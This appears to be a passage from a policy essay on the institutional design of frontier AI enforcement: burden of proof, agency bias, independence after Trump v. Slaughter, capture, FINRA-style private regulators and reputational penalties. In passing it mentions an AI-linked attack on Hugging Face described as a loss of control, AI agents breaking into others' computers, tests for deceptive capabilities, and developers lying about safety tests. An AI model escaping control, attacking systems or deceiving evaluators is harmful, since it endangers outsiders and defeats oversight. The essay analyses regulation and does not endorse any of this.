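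An accused company can defend itself whether the agency or a court decides the case. A developer can answer the AI Office's preliminary findings with its own evidence, so there are already two advocates. An integrated agency may lack a neutral decider, but either a court or a separate committee within the agency, like the one at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, can fill that role. The model also supports the case for a strong defence, which for a developer means enough time to reply and the chance to repeat the regulator's tests.

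At two points in a case, only one side has an advocate. Before the formal accusation, the developer may not know what investigators suspect, and so can't look for evidence that they are wrong. When the agency is about to close the case, the developer also wants it closed, so nobody argues that the model is dangerous. The agency could ask one of its officials to make that argument.

### Learning from silence

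An adversarial procedure can also help a decision-maker interpret missing evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds it strictly better than an inquisitorial procedure, even if an arbitrator who investigates is on average as well informed as the parties. It is better because the arbitrator can choose which party has the burden of proof.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, the developer can prove it 90% of the time. If it is dangerous, the regulator can prove it 30% of the time. When the developer has the burden of proof and offers no proof, the chance that the model is safe falls from 50% to about 9%. When the regulator has the burden and offers no proof, that chance rises to about 59%. The judge learns much more from the developer's silence, because a developer with a safe model could probably have proved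 it was safe.

Frontier developers hold nearly all the evidence about their models, which is a good reason to make them prove that their safeguards work. Under SB 53, the state has the burden of proof, so a court learns less from a developer's silence. But a legislature could shift the burden to developers in either structure. An integrated agency could require a developer to prove its case, as the FDA does with drug companies.

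Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), however, find in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. Their adversarial judge sees the most favourable evidence each side can produce, while their ideal investigating judge averages all of it. If nine evaluations of a safety filter find that 1% of attacks succeed and a tenth finds 11%, the average is 2%. If each side presents only its best result and the judge splits the difference, the estimate is 6%.

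The parties may also distort what they present. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) model parties that can misrepresent evidence at a cost. A rich developer could afford to pay more for a flattering study. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) warn that when the parties pay for their own investigations, differences in wealth can make the results unequal. In the criminal trials they have in mind, the defendant is often the poorer side, but in a case between a state attorney general and OpenAI, the state would be the side at risk of running out of money.

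### What win rates can prove

If agencies favour their own cases, they should win more often before their own judges than in court. The best-known evidence comes from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. In 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* found that in contested cases from October 2010 to March 2015, the SEC won against 90% of defendants before its own administrative law judges and 69% in federal court. Between January 2010 and March 2015, the SEC's commissioners decided appeals by 56 defendants and ruled for the agency on 53 of them (95%).

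The SEC chose where to bring its cases, and that could explain the gap in its win rates even if its own judges were unbiased. Suppose it has 60 easy cases, which it wins 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it wins 60% of the time, and all the judges are equally fair. The SEC brings 50 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones before its own judges, and takes the rest to court. It will win about 89% of the cases before its own judges and 69% of those in court, almost exactly the *Journal*'s figures.

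Selection can also hide bias. An agency that trusts its own judges to rule in its favour might send them its weakest cases. Its win rates in the two places could then be the same even though its own judges were unfair. In a 1984 model of settlement, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides settle the clear cases and fight over the close ones. If both sides know that a judge favours the agency, they will account for that when they settle, so the agency's win rate at trial may not show the bias either.

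Later studies of the SEC found less evidence of bias than the *Journal*'s figures suggest. In a 2016 analysis, David Zaring, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, found little statistical support for the charge that the SEC's judges were biased. Urska Velikonja, another legal scholar, found no robust link between where the SEC brought a case and who won it.

Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard compared the SEC's cases against public companies outside the financial sector before and after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which let the agency seek fines from almost anyone before its own judges. Afterwards, the SEC took fewer of these companies to court, and average fines rose both in court and before the agency's judges. Bias among the in-house judges alone can't easily explain higher fines in both places. But the mix of cases also changed, so the study can't rule bias out.

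The FTC's record is harder to explain without bias. When its commissioners review a ruling by one of the agency's own judges, they consider the same case and evidence as the judge, so differences between cases can't explain why their decisions differ. In 2015, Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, reviewed nearly 20 years of these appeals and found that the commissioners had upheld every ruling for the agency's staff and reversed every ruling against them. In 2023, they reversed another ruling against the staff in the Illumina case.

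Even so, the commissioners vote for a complaint only if they agree with its legal theory, so it is not surprising that they still agree with it later. They have also dismissed complaints, including one against the chemical company DuPont in 1980. But Wright and Angela Diveley found in 2013 that appeals courts reversed the FTC's antitrust decisions more often than those of ordinary federal judges, which makes Wright's pattern more worrying. The number of cases is small, but of the win-rate evidence, this comes closest to showing that people who vote for an accusation find it hard to reject it later.

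### How often courts annul the Commission's decisions

For the European Commission, the closest thing to a win rate is how many of its decisions the courts uphold. Its cartel fines mostly stand. According to its own statistics, it imposed about €9.4 billion in cartel fines between 2005 and 2009, of which about €7.9 billion remained after court rulings and other corrections.

The Commission has had much less success with technology companies. Between 2009 and 2019, it imposed six fines on Intel, Google and Qualcomm for abusing a dominant position. The General Court annulled three, one for each company, and upheld the other three with only small reductions. In one of the Qualcomm cases, the court found in 2022 that the Commission had failed to keep proper records of meetings with other companies and had given too little weight to the fact that Qualcomm was the only workable supplier for most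 of the chips Apple needed. Giving too little weight to a fact that helps the accused is consistent with confirmation bias, but it could also have been an ordinary mistake.

Six fines are too few to give a reliable rate. The contrast with cartels still makes sense, because a cartel member often confesses to get a lower fine, whereas a case about market power depends on the Commission's own analysis. A dispute over whether a model is dangerous would look more like a market-power case.

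Low annulment rates can also be misleading, because they might mean either that the Commission is careful or that the courts are lenient. Foster (2019), in *The Politics of Delegation*, compares European and American competition enforcement from 1975 to 2017 and concludes that the Commission faced little risk of being overruled by judges. The three annulments came later, in 2022 and 2024, so the courts may have become stricter.

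The Commission also abandons many of its investigations into abuse of dominance, which Heim (2021) studies in *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence*. This is evidence that its officials don't always press on with a case once they have started. But it also means that the cases that reach court are the ones the Commission had most confidence in, so losing half of them would be worse than losing half of a random sample of its cases.

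Officials make many of these choices out of public view. The European Union's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), a note to the OECD, explains that the Commission's competition department makes most of the day-to-day decisions in an investigation. The OECD's *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* recommends that authorities consider publishing guidance on how they choose cases. An AI regulator could go further and publish figures on the cases it closes, with its reasons, so that outsiders can compare those cases with the ones it pursues.

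### A separate court does not stop a biased enforcer

Slater and colleagues claim that prosecutorial bias doesn't arise when an authority has to prosecute before an independent court. This is true of the final decision but not of the decision to sue. An attorney general's staff can become just as attached to their theory as a Commission case team can. If they sue a developer that did nothing wrong, a judge may eventually rule in its favor, but by then the developer will have spent years and a great deal of money on the case, and perhaps delayed a model.

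A legislature could therefore also separate the people who investigate from those who bring the charge, as criminal justice systems often do. In England and Wales, the police investigated and prosecuted most crimes until 1986, when the new Crown Prosecution Service took over the prosecutions. Regulators have generally kept both jobs. In *The Investigation and Prosecution of Regulatory Offences* (2011), Garoupa, Ogus and Sanders use economics to examine when it makes sense to combine them, and point out that most systems fall somewhere between full separation and full integration.

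New York's RAISE Act comes fairly close to separating the investigator from the decision-maker. The drawback is that one office has to hand cases over to another, but the handover also lets lawyers in the Attorney General's office who are new to a case review it and turn it down. For a regulator with one or two cases a year, having a lawyer from outside the investigating team argue against each complaint before the agency files it would be cheaper than using two offices.

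Judges have biases of their own. *Prosecuting from the bench* (Berryessa, 2023) describes how judges who used to be prosecutors may favour the prosecution, because of who chooses that career and the habits it teaches. The argument is mostly theoretical, but it matters for a specialist AI tribunal because most people qualified to sit on one have worked for a developer or a government body that tests models.

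### Condemning a safe model or clearing a dangerous one

A decision-maker who is too ready to believe accusations will harm more innocent companies but miss fewer guilty ones. *The Psychology of Competition Agencies* sets out a theory in which competition officials overestimate how likely companies are to have broken the law. This pessimism can make society better off overall, although it leaves companies that obey the law worse off.

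In a made-up example, a regulator investigates 100 frontier AI models, 20 of which are dangerous. If the agency judges its own cases, it stops 19 of the dangerous models and 16 safe ones. A neutral court would stop 15 of the dangerous models and 4 safe ones. The court stops 12 fewer safe models but lets 4 more dangerous ones through, so it does better only if clearing a dangerous model is less than three times as harmful as stopping a safe one.

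In the earlier example of an emergency order, wrongly stopping a model for 45 days cost $900 million, and each day that a dangerous model kept running added $100 million in expected harm. On those figures, the biased agency does better if a dangerous model cleared by the court would run for more than 27 days, so some bias towards stopping models might seem worthwhile for the worst risks.

Letting a biased investigator decide would be a bad way to make enforcement more cautious. A legislature that wants more caution can lower the standard of proof for stopping a model and have a neutral person apply it. The developer could then still win with good evidence, which someone who has already made up their mind may not read properly. The lower standard could apply to temporary orders, and the usual one to fines.

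Bias can also make an agency less cautious. A supervisor who approved a developer's safety framework in January has a reason to doubt a report in June that the framework failed. De Cooman calls this reluctance to contradict one's earlier decisions *commitment bias*. It could lead an agency to clear a dangerous model or condemn a safe one, depending on what the agency had already decided.

Foster's comparison of the two Microsoft cases shows that neutral judges can't prevent every serious mistake of leniency. The US Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998 and won, but the appeals courts refused to order changes to the company's structure, and after a change of president the department stopped most of its monitoring. Microsoft largely carried on as before. The European Commission ordered detailed changes to how the company did business, and fined it three more times when it did not comply.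 Many experts doubt that either case was justified, so it is hard to say which outcome was the mistake. With a dangerous AI model, the mistake might become obvious only when it is too late to correct.

Nobody is likely to appeal when an agency wrongly clears a dangerous model, so staff who had no part in the original decision could re-examine some closed cases, starting with those about the most capable models.

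## Independence from governments and from industry

Staff who re-examine closed cases can catch honest mistakes, but they are much less useful if their superiors closed the case because a minister, a foreign government or the developer asked them to. Outside pressure can also lead a regulator to open a case, for example if a president wants an investigation of a company whose chief executive has criticised him.

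### Where outsiders can influence a case

If a developer skips safety tests it promised to run, outsiders have several chances to influence the case before anyone rules on it.

| Stage | Integrated agency | Prosecutor and court |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government chooses both the people who bring cases and the people who decide them | The government or the voters choose the prosecutor; many judges took office under earlier governments |
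| Budget | One cut can weaken investigation and decision together | A cut can starve the prosecutor, but the courts have their own budget |
| Opening | The agency chooses its cases | The prosecutor chooses, and a judge cannot order a case |
| Settlement | The agency can usually settle without a court | A judge often has to approve a settlement, but not a decision to drop an investigation |
| Decision | The agency decides, and a court may review the decision later | A judge decides |

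A separate court matters most when a case is decided and has almost no effect on whether one is opened. It therefore protects a developer from a malicious case better than it protects the public from a favour to the developer. A president who orders a baseless lawsuit will probably lose in court, but if he blocks a well-founded one, it never reaches a judge.

A 1974 law requires a judge to check that settlements of federal civil antitrust suits are in the public interest, but the judge has no settlement to review if the government never sues. In 2025 the US Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, a rival maker of network equipment, and settled shortly before the trial. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed that July, said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement, which the department denied.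 The judge let a group of state attorneys general take part in the review.

### What independence costs

*Competition agencies, independence, and the political process* (Kovacic, 2011) describes a completely insulated competition agency. Politicians could not steer its cases or policy or control its funding, outsiders could not see its records, and courts could barely review its decisions. Kovacic, who chaired the FTC in 2008 and 2009, thinks hardly any country would accept such an agency if it had real power, because it would answer to nobody. He would keep politicians out of individual cases but let them comment on general policy. Applied to AI, this rule would let a senator tell a regulator at a hearing that it was too strict about new releases, but not ask it to clear a particular model.

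How much independence an agency needs also depends on its task. *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (Kovacic and Winerman, 2015) argues that an agency needs the most independence when it judges a case, a high degree when it decides whether to bring one, and less when it studies an industry. The paper also argues that too much independence could stop an agency from giving useful advice on new laws, because politicians consult people they know.

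An agency without political support can also lose its powers. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed ambitious rules, including limits on television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which briefly shut it down, and then restricted its powers.

According to Kovacic, agencies with more power face more pressure, and a vague law makes it worse. Because the FTC can act against "unfair" conduct, legislators can urge it to pursue almost anything, and companies can accuse it of exceeding its authority whenever it does. An AI regulator that enforced a duty to keep risks "acceptable" would face the same pressure from legislators and companies.

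These arguments favour separating the power to decide cases from the work of investigating and advising. An agency that does all three needs close contact with politicians to advise them, but distance from them to judge cases fairly. If a court judges the cases, the agency can stay in touch with politicians without putting the fairness of the verdict at risk.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For about 90 years, the United States had a compromise in which Congress could put an agency under several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the President could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commissioners' work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

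In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of the "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance" that the statute required for removal. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

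Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. He held that three of the FTC's powers are executive: making binding rules, enforcing the law through in-house adjudication, and suing in federal court. Congress therefore cannot cite an agency's judge-like work as a reason to protect its heads from dismissal. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

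The Supreme Court left some questions open:

- The Federal Reserve may be different because it follows the tradition of the early national banks. In a separate ruling that day, the Court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before Trump fired her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.
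- The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court.
- Some bodies that Congress creates have no executive power at all, for example because they only gather information for legislators.

None of these would help an AI commission much. It would have no predecessor like the early national banks, and a body that only gathered information could not fine anyone. The Tax Court is a more promising model. Its judges serve 15-year terms, and the President can remove them only for cause. Congress could create a similar AI court, but nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let the AI court's judges keep that protection.

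If Congress created an AI commission that could both charge developers and judge them, the President could dismiss commissioners halfway through a case because they seemed likely to rule against a company he favoured. Even without dismissals, commissioners who want to keep their jobs might rule the way they think he wants. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, noted that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but now under the President's control. He also warned that a President can now coordinate agencies, so a company that escapes one may face another. Gorsuch would return such disputes to judges and juries.

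The President can also tell the Justice Department whether to sue a developer. Under *Slaughter*, a commission and a prosecutor are therefore in a similar position when they open a case, but the commission is less independent when it decides one. An appeal would only partly fix this, because the court would normally defer to the commission on the facts.

Roberts argued that little independence was at stake, because agencies that the President does not control are often controlled by Congress. Kovacic's history of the FTC partly supports him. Congress wanted the agency to be independent of the President but not of Congress, and one of the law's main sponsors reassured colleagues that they could always abolish the agency. Still, an agency that has to satisfy both a President and a divided Congress has some freedom to act on its own, especially when the President and Congress disagree. Justice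 Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that some government decisions should depend on judgement and expertise as well as on who holds office.

### How secure judges are

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, and Congress may not cut their pay. Congress can remove a judge only by impeachment, and the Senate has only ever convicted eight. Presidents choose judges partly for their views but cannot punish them for a ruling.

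A California judge hearing a case under SB 53 would have less protection. Trial judges there serve six-year terms and then must stand for election, although most face no opponent. Judges at the EU's General Court also serve six-year terms, and national governments decide whether to reappoint them. To protect them, the court issues a single judgment without recording who disagreed, so a government can't tell how its own judge voted.

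All of these judges still have more job security than an American commissioner. They also have less reason to please a developer or a government, because a judge with a varied caseload may never see either again.

### Trade threats and the European Commission

In the EU, national governments nominate the commissioners who would vote on a fine against an AI developer. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but some commissioners negotiate with governments as part of their job.

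This became a problem in September 2025, when the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology. According to press reports, it delayed the announcement after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. A few days later, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. President Trump responded the same day by threatening a trade investigation, which could have led to new tariffs.

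The pressure increased after the Commission fined X in December 2025. The US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later, the State Department barred five people from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen digital regulation, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

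The Commission imposed both fines despite these threats. But outsiders cannot see any cases that officials decided not to open, or any fines they reduced before proposing them. The same problem could arise with OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, if the Commission opens proceedings against them over the summer's incidents.

If the Commission had to ask a court for a fine, the commissioners would still decide whether to bring the case, so Washington could still threaten them. Once the case was before the court, Washington would have little reason to threaten them over the verdict, because they would not decide it. It could demand that they withdraw the case, but withdrawing a public accusation would be more embarrassing than quietly delaying a decision.

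The EU could also give the decision to a specialised agency. Its securities regulator, ESMA, already fines credit-rating agencies. However, a 1958 judgment, *Meroni*, limits how much discretion the EU can give such an agency, so lawmakers might first have to make the AI Act's duties more precise.

### Elected attorneys general

American state attorneys general hold office independently of the President. Voters elect them in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois, the three with frontier AI laws. The federal government can still make their work harder. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

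Elections make attorneys general accountable to people whom a dangerous model might harm, but they also reward cases that voters understand. A lawsuit over a teenager's death linked to a chatbot will get far more attention than one over missing test records, even if the records matter more for preventing a catastrophe. Many attorneys general hope to become governor, which gives them a reason to announce investigations early and seek publicity for them. Bonta announced his subpoena to OpenAI about five weeks before the November 2026 election for his office and sued 13 days after it. The timing doesn't establish his motives, but it raises a question about electoral influence that would not arise with an official who never faces voters.

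Local accountability can also favour the developers. San Francisco is home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and California depends on taxes from technology companies and their employees. California's attorney general might worry about driving these companies away, which would matter much less to an attorney general in a state without an AI industry.

Companies can also approach these officials through donations. The Republican and Democratic associations that help elect attorneys general accept corporate contributions of any size. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that lobbyists were using donations and meetings at expensive conferences to persuade attorneys general to drop investigations or agree to favourable settlements. In 2025 AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a fund of more than $100 million to oppose what they regard as excessive regulation.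 Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Both efforts have concentrated on legislators, but similar funds could easily support or oppose a candidate for attorney general.

A judge can reject a lawsuit that an attorney general brought out of ambition, but nobody checks whether a donation persuaded an attorney general not to sue.

### Capture by the companies

A regulator can also drift towards the industry's view without donations. Because there are only a few frontier developers, its staff would talk to the same people every week and depend on them for information. Many of the staff would have worked for a developer or would hope to later. The staff might start to share the companies' assumptions about which risks are realistic.

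*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a risk that any body evaluating frontier models will depend on the developers it evaluates. Expertise has moved into the companies, and developers decide with each release what outside evaluators may see, so an evaluator who writes a harsh report may get less access next time. The article recommends that companies commit to several years of funding and access, including access to models they use only internally. It also calls for stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluation does not become a route to a job at a developer.

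The evidence on such job moves is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers who had worked on SEC cases between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skills. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

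An AI evaluator's position is closer to the examiner's than to the SEC lawyer's. An evaluator who wants to leave government will often apply to one of the few companies whose models she tested, just as the examiners' future employers were the applicants. The SEC lawyers' future employers, by contrast, profited when companies feared the SEC, because those companies paid for good lawyers.

A separate court limits capture in the cases it hears, because judges do not depend on developers for information between cases and do not usually hope to work for them. But it cannot act on cases the enforcer never brings. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that US judges should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, and Kovacic and Winerman point out that no court reviews the FTC's decisions not to prosecute. Under European competition law, by contrast, someone whose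 complaint the Commission rejects can challenge the rejection in court. The AI Act does not say that downstream providers who complain are entitled to a formal answer.

A second enforcer may help more than a second decision-maker. Suppose each of two enforcers misses 70% of the cases it should bring. If they miss cases for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 49% of them. In practice, both would miss more than that, because they would read the same incident reports and might hire from the same companies. But a developer would find it harder to win over three state attorneys general and a federal agency than one regulator. The drawback is that several enforcers may also pursue the same innocent developer.

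### A private regulator for AI

In the summer of 2026, several proposals offered a different way to keep AI regulation away from politicians. They would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's enforcement staff investigate a broker and bring charges. A panel of one hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry decides the case. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

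Google proposed such a body for AI in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition for releasing a model in the United States.

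The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Their unnamed sources said Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set the standards. In July the White House was still reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

These proposals said much more about testing than about enforcement. Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, points out that they did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. He proposes that enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, audit developers. Most disputes would end in an agreed remedy. If a developer refused, someone within the organisation would formally decide the case, and the developer could appeal to the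 organisation's board and then, as at FINRA, to the supervising agency and a federal court.

Thomas's main argument, which follows from *Slaughter*, is that if the President can dismiss the head of any federal regulator, a private board may be the best remaining way to keep a regulator independent. Only the board could remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. To prevent capture, independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three, as at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. A new member would need majority support from both groups. Funding would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold it.

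However, the supervising agency, which the President would control, would keep a lot of influence. It could veto new board members, approve or reject the budget, write its own rules if the board's were inadequate, and hear appeals. Thomas would let courts review disputes over its rules, but a developer with allies in the White House might still win its appeal to the agency.

Industry influence would also remain. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They also mention a concern that board members who represent the public can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so their majority may not last. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation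 Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a similar lesson from finance and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to letting one private organisation write the standards, inspect developers, judge disputes and block releases, because it could then decide which companies can compete. Cato expects the government to take over such a body gradually, as happened with the stockbrokers' self-regulators. Congress gave them wide discretion in the 1930s, but by 1975 it had found the results inadequate and greatly expanded the SEC's control over them.

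Courts can also require government supervision of private regulators, as a recent case shows. FINRA ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, to stop certain conduct, then accused it of disobeying and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. A broker can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC had reviewed it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington found this probably unconstitutional, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let the rest of the proceedings continue. The ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, not smaller penalties. An order blocking a frontier developer's main model would have an effect similar to expulsion.

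Cato would therefore split the work among several private evaluators, each overseen by the federal agency with expertise in its subject, such as the health department for biological risks. The evaluators could set standards and run tests, but they could suspend a model or fine a developer only after a federal agency had promptly and independently reviewed the decision. Otherwise, only an agency could impose those penalties. This would reduce the power of any one private body, but Cato admits that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Some incidents would also fit more than one category. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was both a loss of control and a cyberattack.

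The reasoning in *Alpine* also creates a difficulty for Thomas. The private board is supposed to keep serious decisions away from the President, but the more serious a decision is, the more likely a federal agency must approve it before it takes effect, and after *Slaughter* the President can dismiss whoever runs that agency.

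## Reputation: the agency's standing and the company's

A President who can legally dismiss the head of a regulator may still hesitate to do so if the public trusts the agency. The commissioner of the FDA, the US drug regulator, has never had legal protection against dismissal. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) nevertheless describes the FDA as strong enough to control which drugs an industry may sell, and attributes most of that strength to its reputation.

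### How a reputation becomes power

Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, starts with an agency's *audiences*, meaning the people who can affect it and the people it affects. The FDA's audiences include patients, doctors, drug companies, journalists, Congress and the courts. According to *Drug Kingpin*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, they judge the agency's results, its technical skill, its respect for the procedures that law and science require, and its moral purpose. Audiences differ in what they care about, so a judge may look mainly at procedure, which most of the public knows nothing about. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public trusts the FDA because people believe it has kept them safe and generally "gets it right".

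The most important episode in his history is thalidomide. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the company withdrew its application. Later in 1962, Congress gave the FDA much stronger powers, including the power to demand proof that a drug works.

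A drug company that publicly fights an agency doctors trust may damage its own product's reputation. Companies therefore consult the FDA before they begin trials, and often follow advice that does not legally bind them. An AI regulator with a similar reputation could get a developer to repeat a doubtful test simply by asking.

But Carpenter also sees reputation as a constraint. People harmed by a dangerous drug the FDA approved are easier to identify than people who died waiting for a good one. In the 1980s, AIDS patients drew attention to the second group by protesting outside the agency's headquarters, and the FDA gave patients faster access to experimental drugs. A regulator that let a dangerous AI model through would have the same reason to be too strict afterwards.

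### What each structure puts at stake

An integrated agency both investigates and decides, so it gets the credit if its decision stands and the blame if a court annuls it. The European Commission, for example, had blocked 18 mergers by the end of 2001, five of them that year. After losing three court cases over blocked mergers in 2002, it blocked only one more before June 2007. Companies also proposed fewer mergers for a few years, so the judgments were probably not the only cause of the drop. Still, a bad loss in court gives an agency good reason to doubt its next case and companies good reason to resist it.

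The agency also has to bear criticism of its decisions by itself. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A regulator that prosecutes its cases in court can gain some of the court's legitimacy, because a company will find it harder to dismiss a finding as bureaucratic prejudice if it comes from a judge who heard both sides.

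The prosecutor also risks losing in public. In November 2009 a jury in Brooklyn acquitted two managers of failed hedge funds at the bank Bear Stearns, in the US Justice Department's first major trial over the financial crisis. In a 2017 book, the journalist Jesse Eisinger argues that defeats like this made the department's prosecutors timid, and that they came to prefer settling with companies to putting executives on trial.

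Those prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but civil regulators can also become too cautious. When Rod Sims took over Australia's competition and consumer authority in 2011, it was winning nearly all its cases. He saw this as a sign that it was avoiding risky cases, and said it should bring more of them.

California's first case under SB 53 will attract a lot of attention, and losing it could make the law look weak. An attorney general might therefore prefer to sue a developer that published no safety framework rather than one whose test for dangerous autonomy looks inadequate. He would be more likely to win, but other developers would learn nothing about how good their tests have to be. An integrated agency can be just as cautious with less embarrassment, since it can quietly drop a weak case or accept commitments.

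### What publicity costs a company

A regulator's announcement can cost a company much more than the fine. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) measured this cost using British cases from January 2001 to January 2011. The enforcers were the Financial Services Authority, which preceded the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the London Stock Exchange. They normally announced a case only once, when it was over, together with the penalty. In the United States, news of an investigation, a finding and a fine may reach investors over several years, so it is hard to tell which of them moved the share price.

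Of the 341 cases, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. The researchers dropped 28 of these because the news was already public and another 15 for reasons such as unrelated news about the company around the same day, which left 40.

For each company, they used 260 days of earlier trading to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated the *abnormal return* for each day around the announcement:

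*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ).

Here *R* is the change in the company's share price, *R*ₘ is the change in the market, and *α* and *β* describe the usual relationship between them. If a share that normally matches the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. The researchers added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after. They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the loss, and treated the rest as damage to the company's reputation.

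On average, the companies lost 1.68% of their market value. Fines accounted for 0.15 percentage points of that and compensation for 0.12, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41% of market value. That is about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. The paper's conclusion gives the reputational loss as nine times the fines and compensation together, but its averages support that figure only for fines.

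The reputational loss depended heavily on who was harmed. In 26 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, and the loss averaged 2.31%. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, as when a bank failed to guard against money laundering. Share prices in those cases rose by 0.24%, which could easily be chance, even though the fines were larger. Customers who learn that a company cheats its customers will want better terms or go elsewhere, but they may not care much if its carelessness harms outsiders.

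Forty cases is a small sample. When Armour and colleagues restored nearly all the cases they had dropped, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests, but the gap between customers and outsiders remained.

That gap matters for frontier AI because the worst harms would fall mostly on outsiders. Most people killed by a biological weapon would have had no contract with the company whose model helped design it. In a column for VoxEU, the three researchers concluded that penalties should be much greater when outsiders suffer, since the market does not punish the company. By that reasoning, SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation is far too low for a developer that ignores a catastrophic risk.

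Customers may still react if they think the same thing could happen to them. A business that gives a developer's AI agent access to its computers has reason to worry when that developer's agents break into someone else's. A finding that a developer lied about its safety tests would also resemble the cases where companies misled their own customers.

The market's reaction to a finding would be hard to measure at developers that have no listed shares. OpenAI, for example, was still privately held when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. It could lose contracts, staff or investors after a finding, but those losses might not show up for months, and other news would affect them too. Alphabet and Meta have listed shares, but both make most of their money from advertising, so a finding about one AI model might hardly move their share prices. A regulator that cut a fine because it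 expected investors to penalize the developer as well would be guessing at the size of that penalty.

### When a case becomes public

A prosecutorial regulator has to make its allegations public when it sues, because anyone can normally read a complaint filed in an American court, often weeks before the company files its answer. An attorney general can also announce an investigation earlier, as Bonta did with his subpoena to OpenAI.

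An integrated agency can keep a case quiet for longer, but its officials may choose not to. At first, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, without naming them. On 9 October 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also said there was a clear danger that AI companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough.

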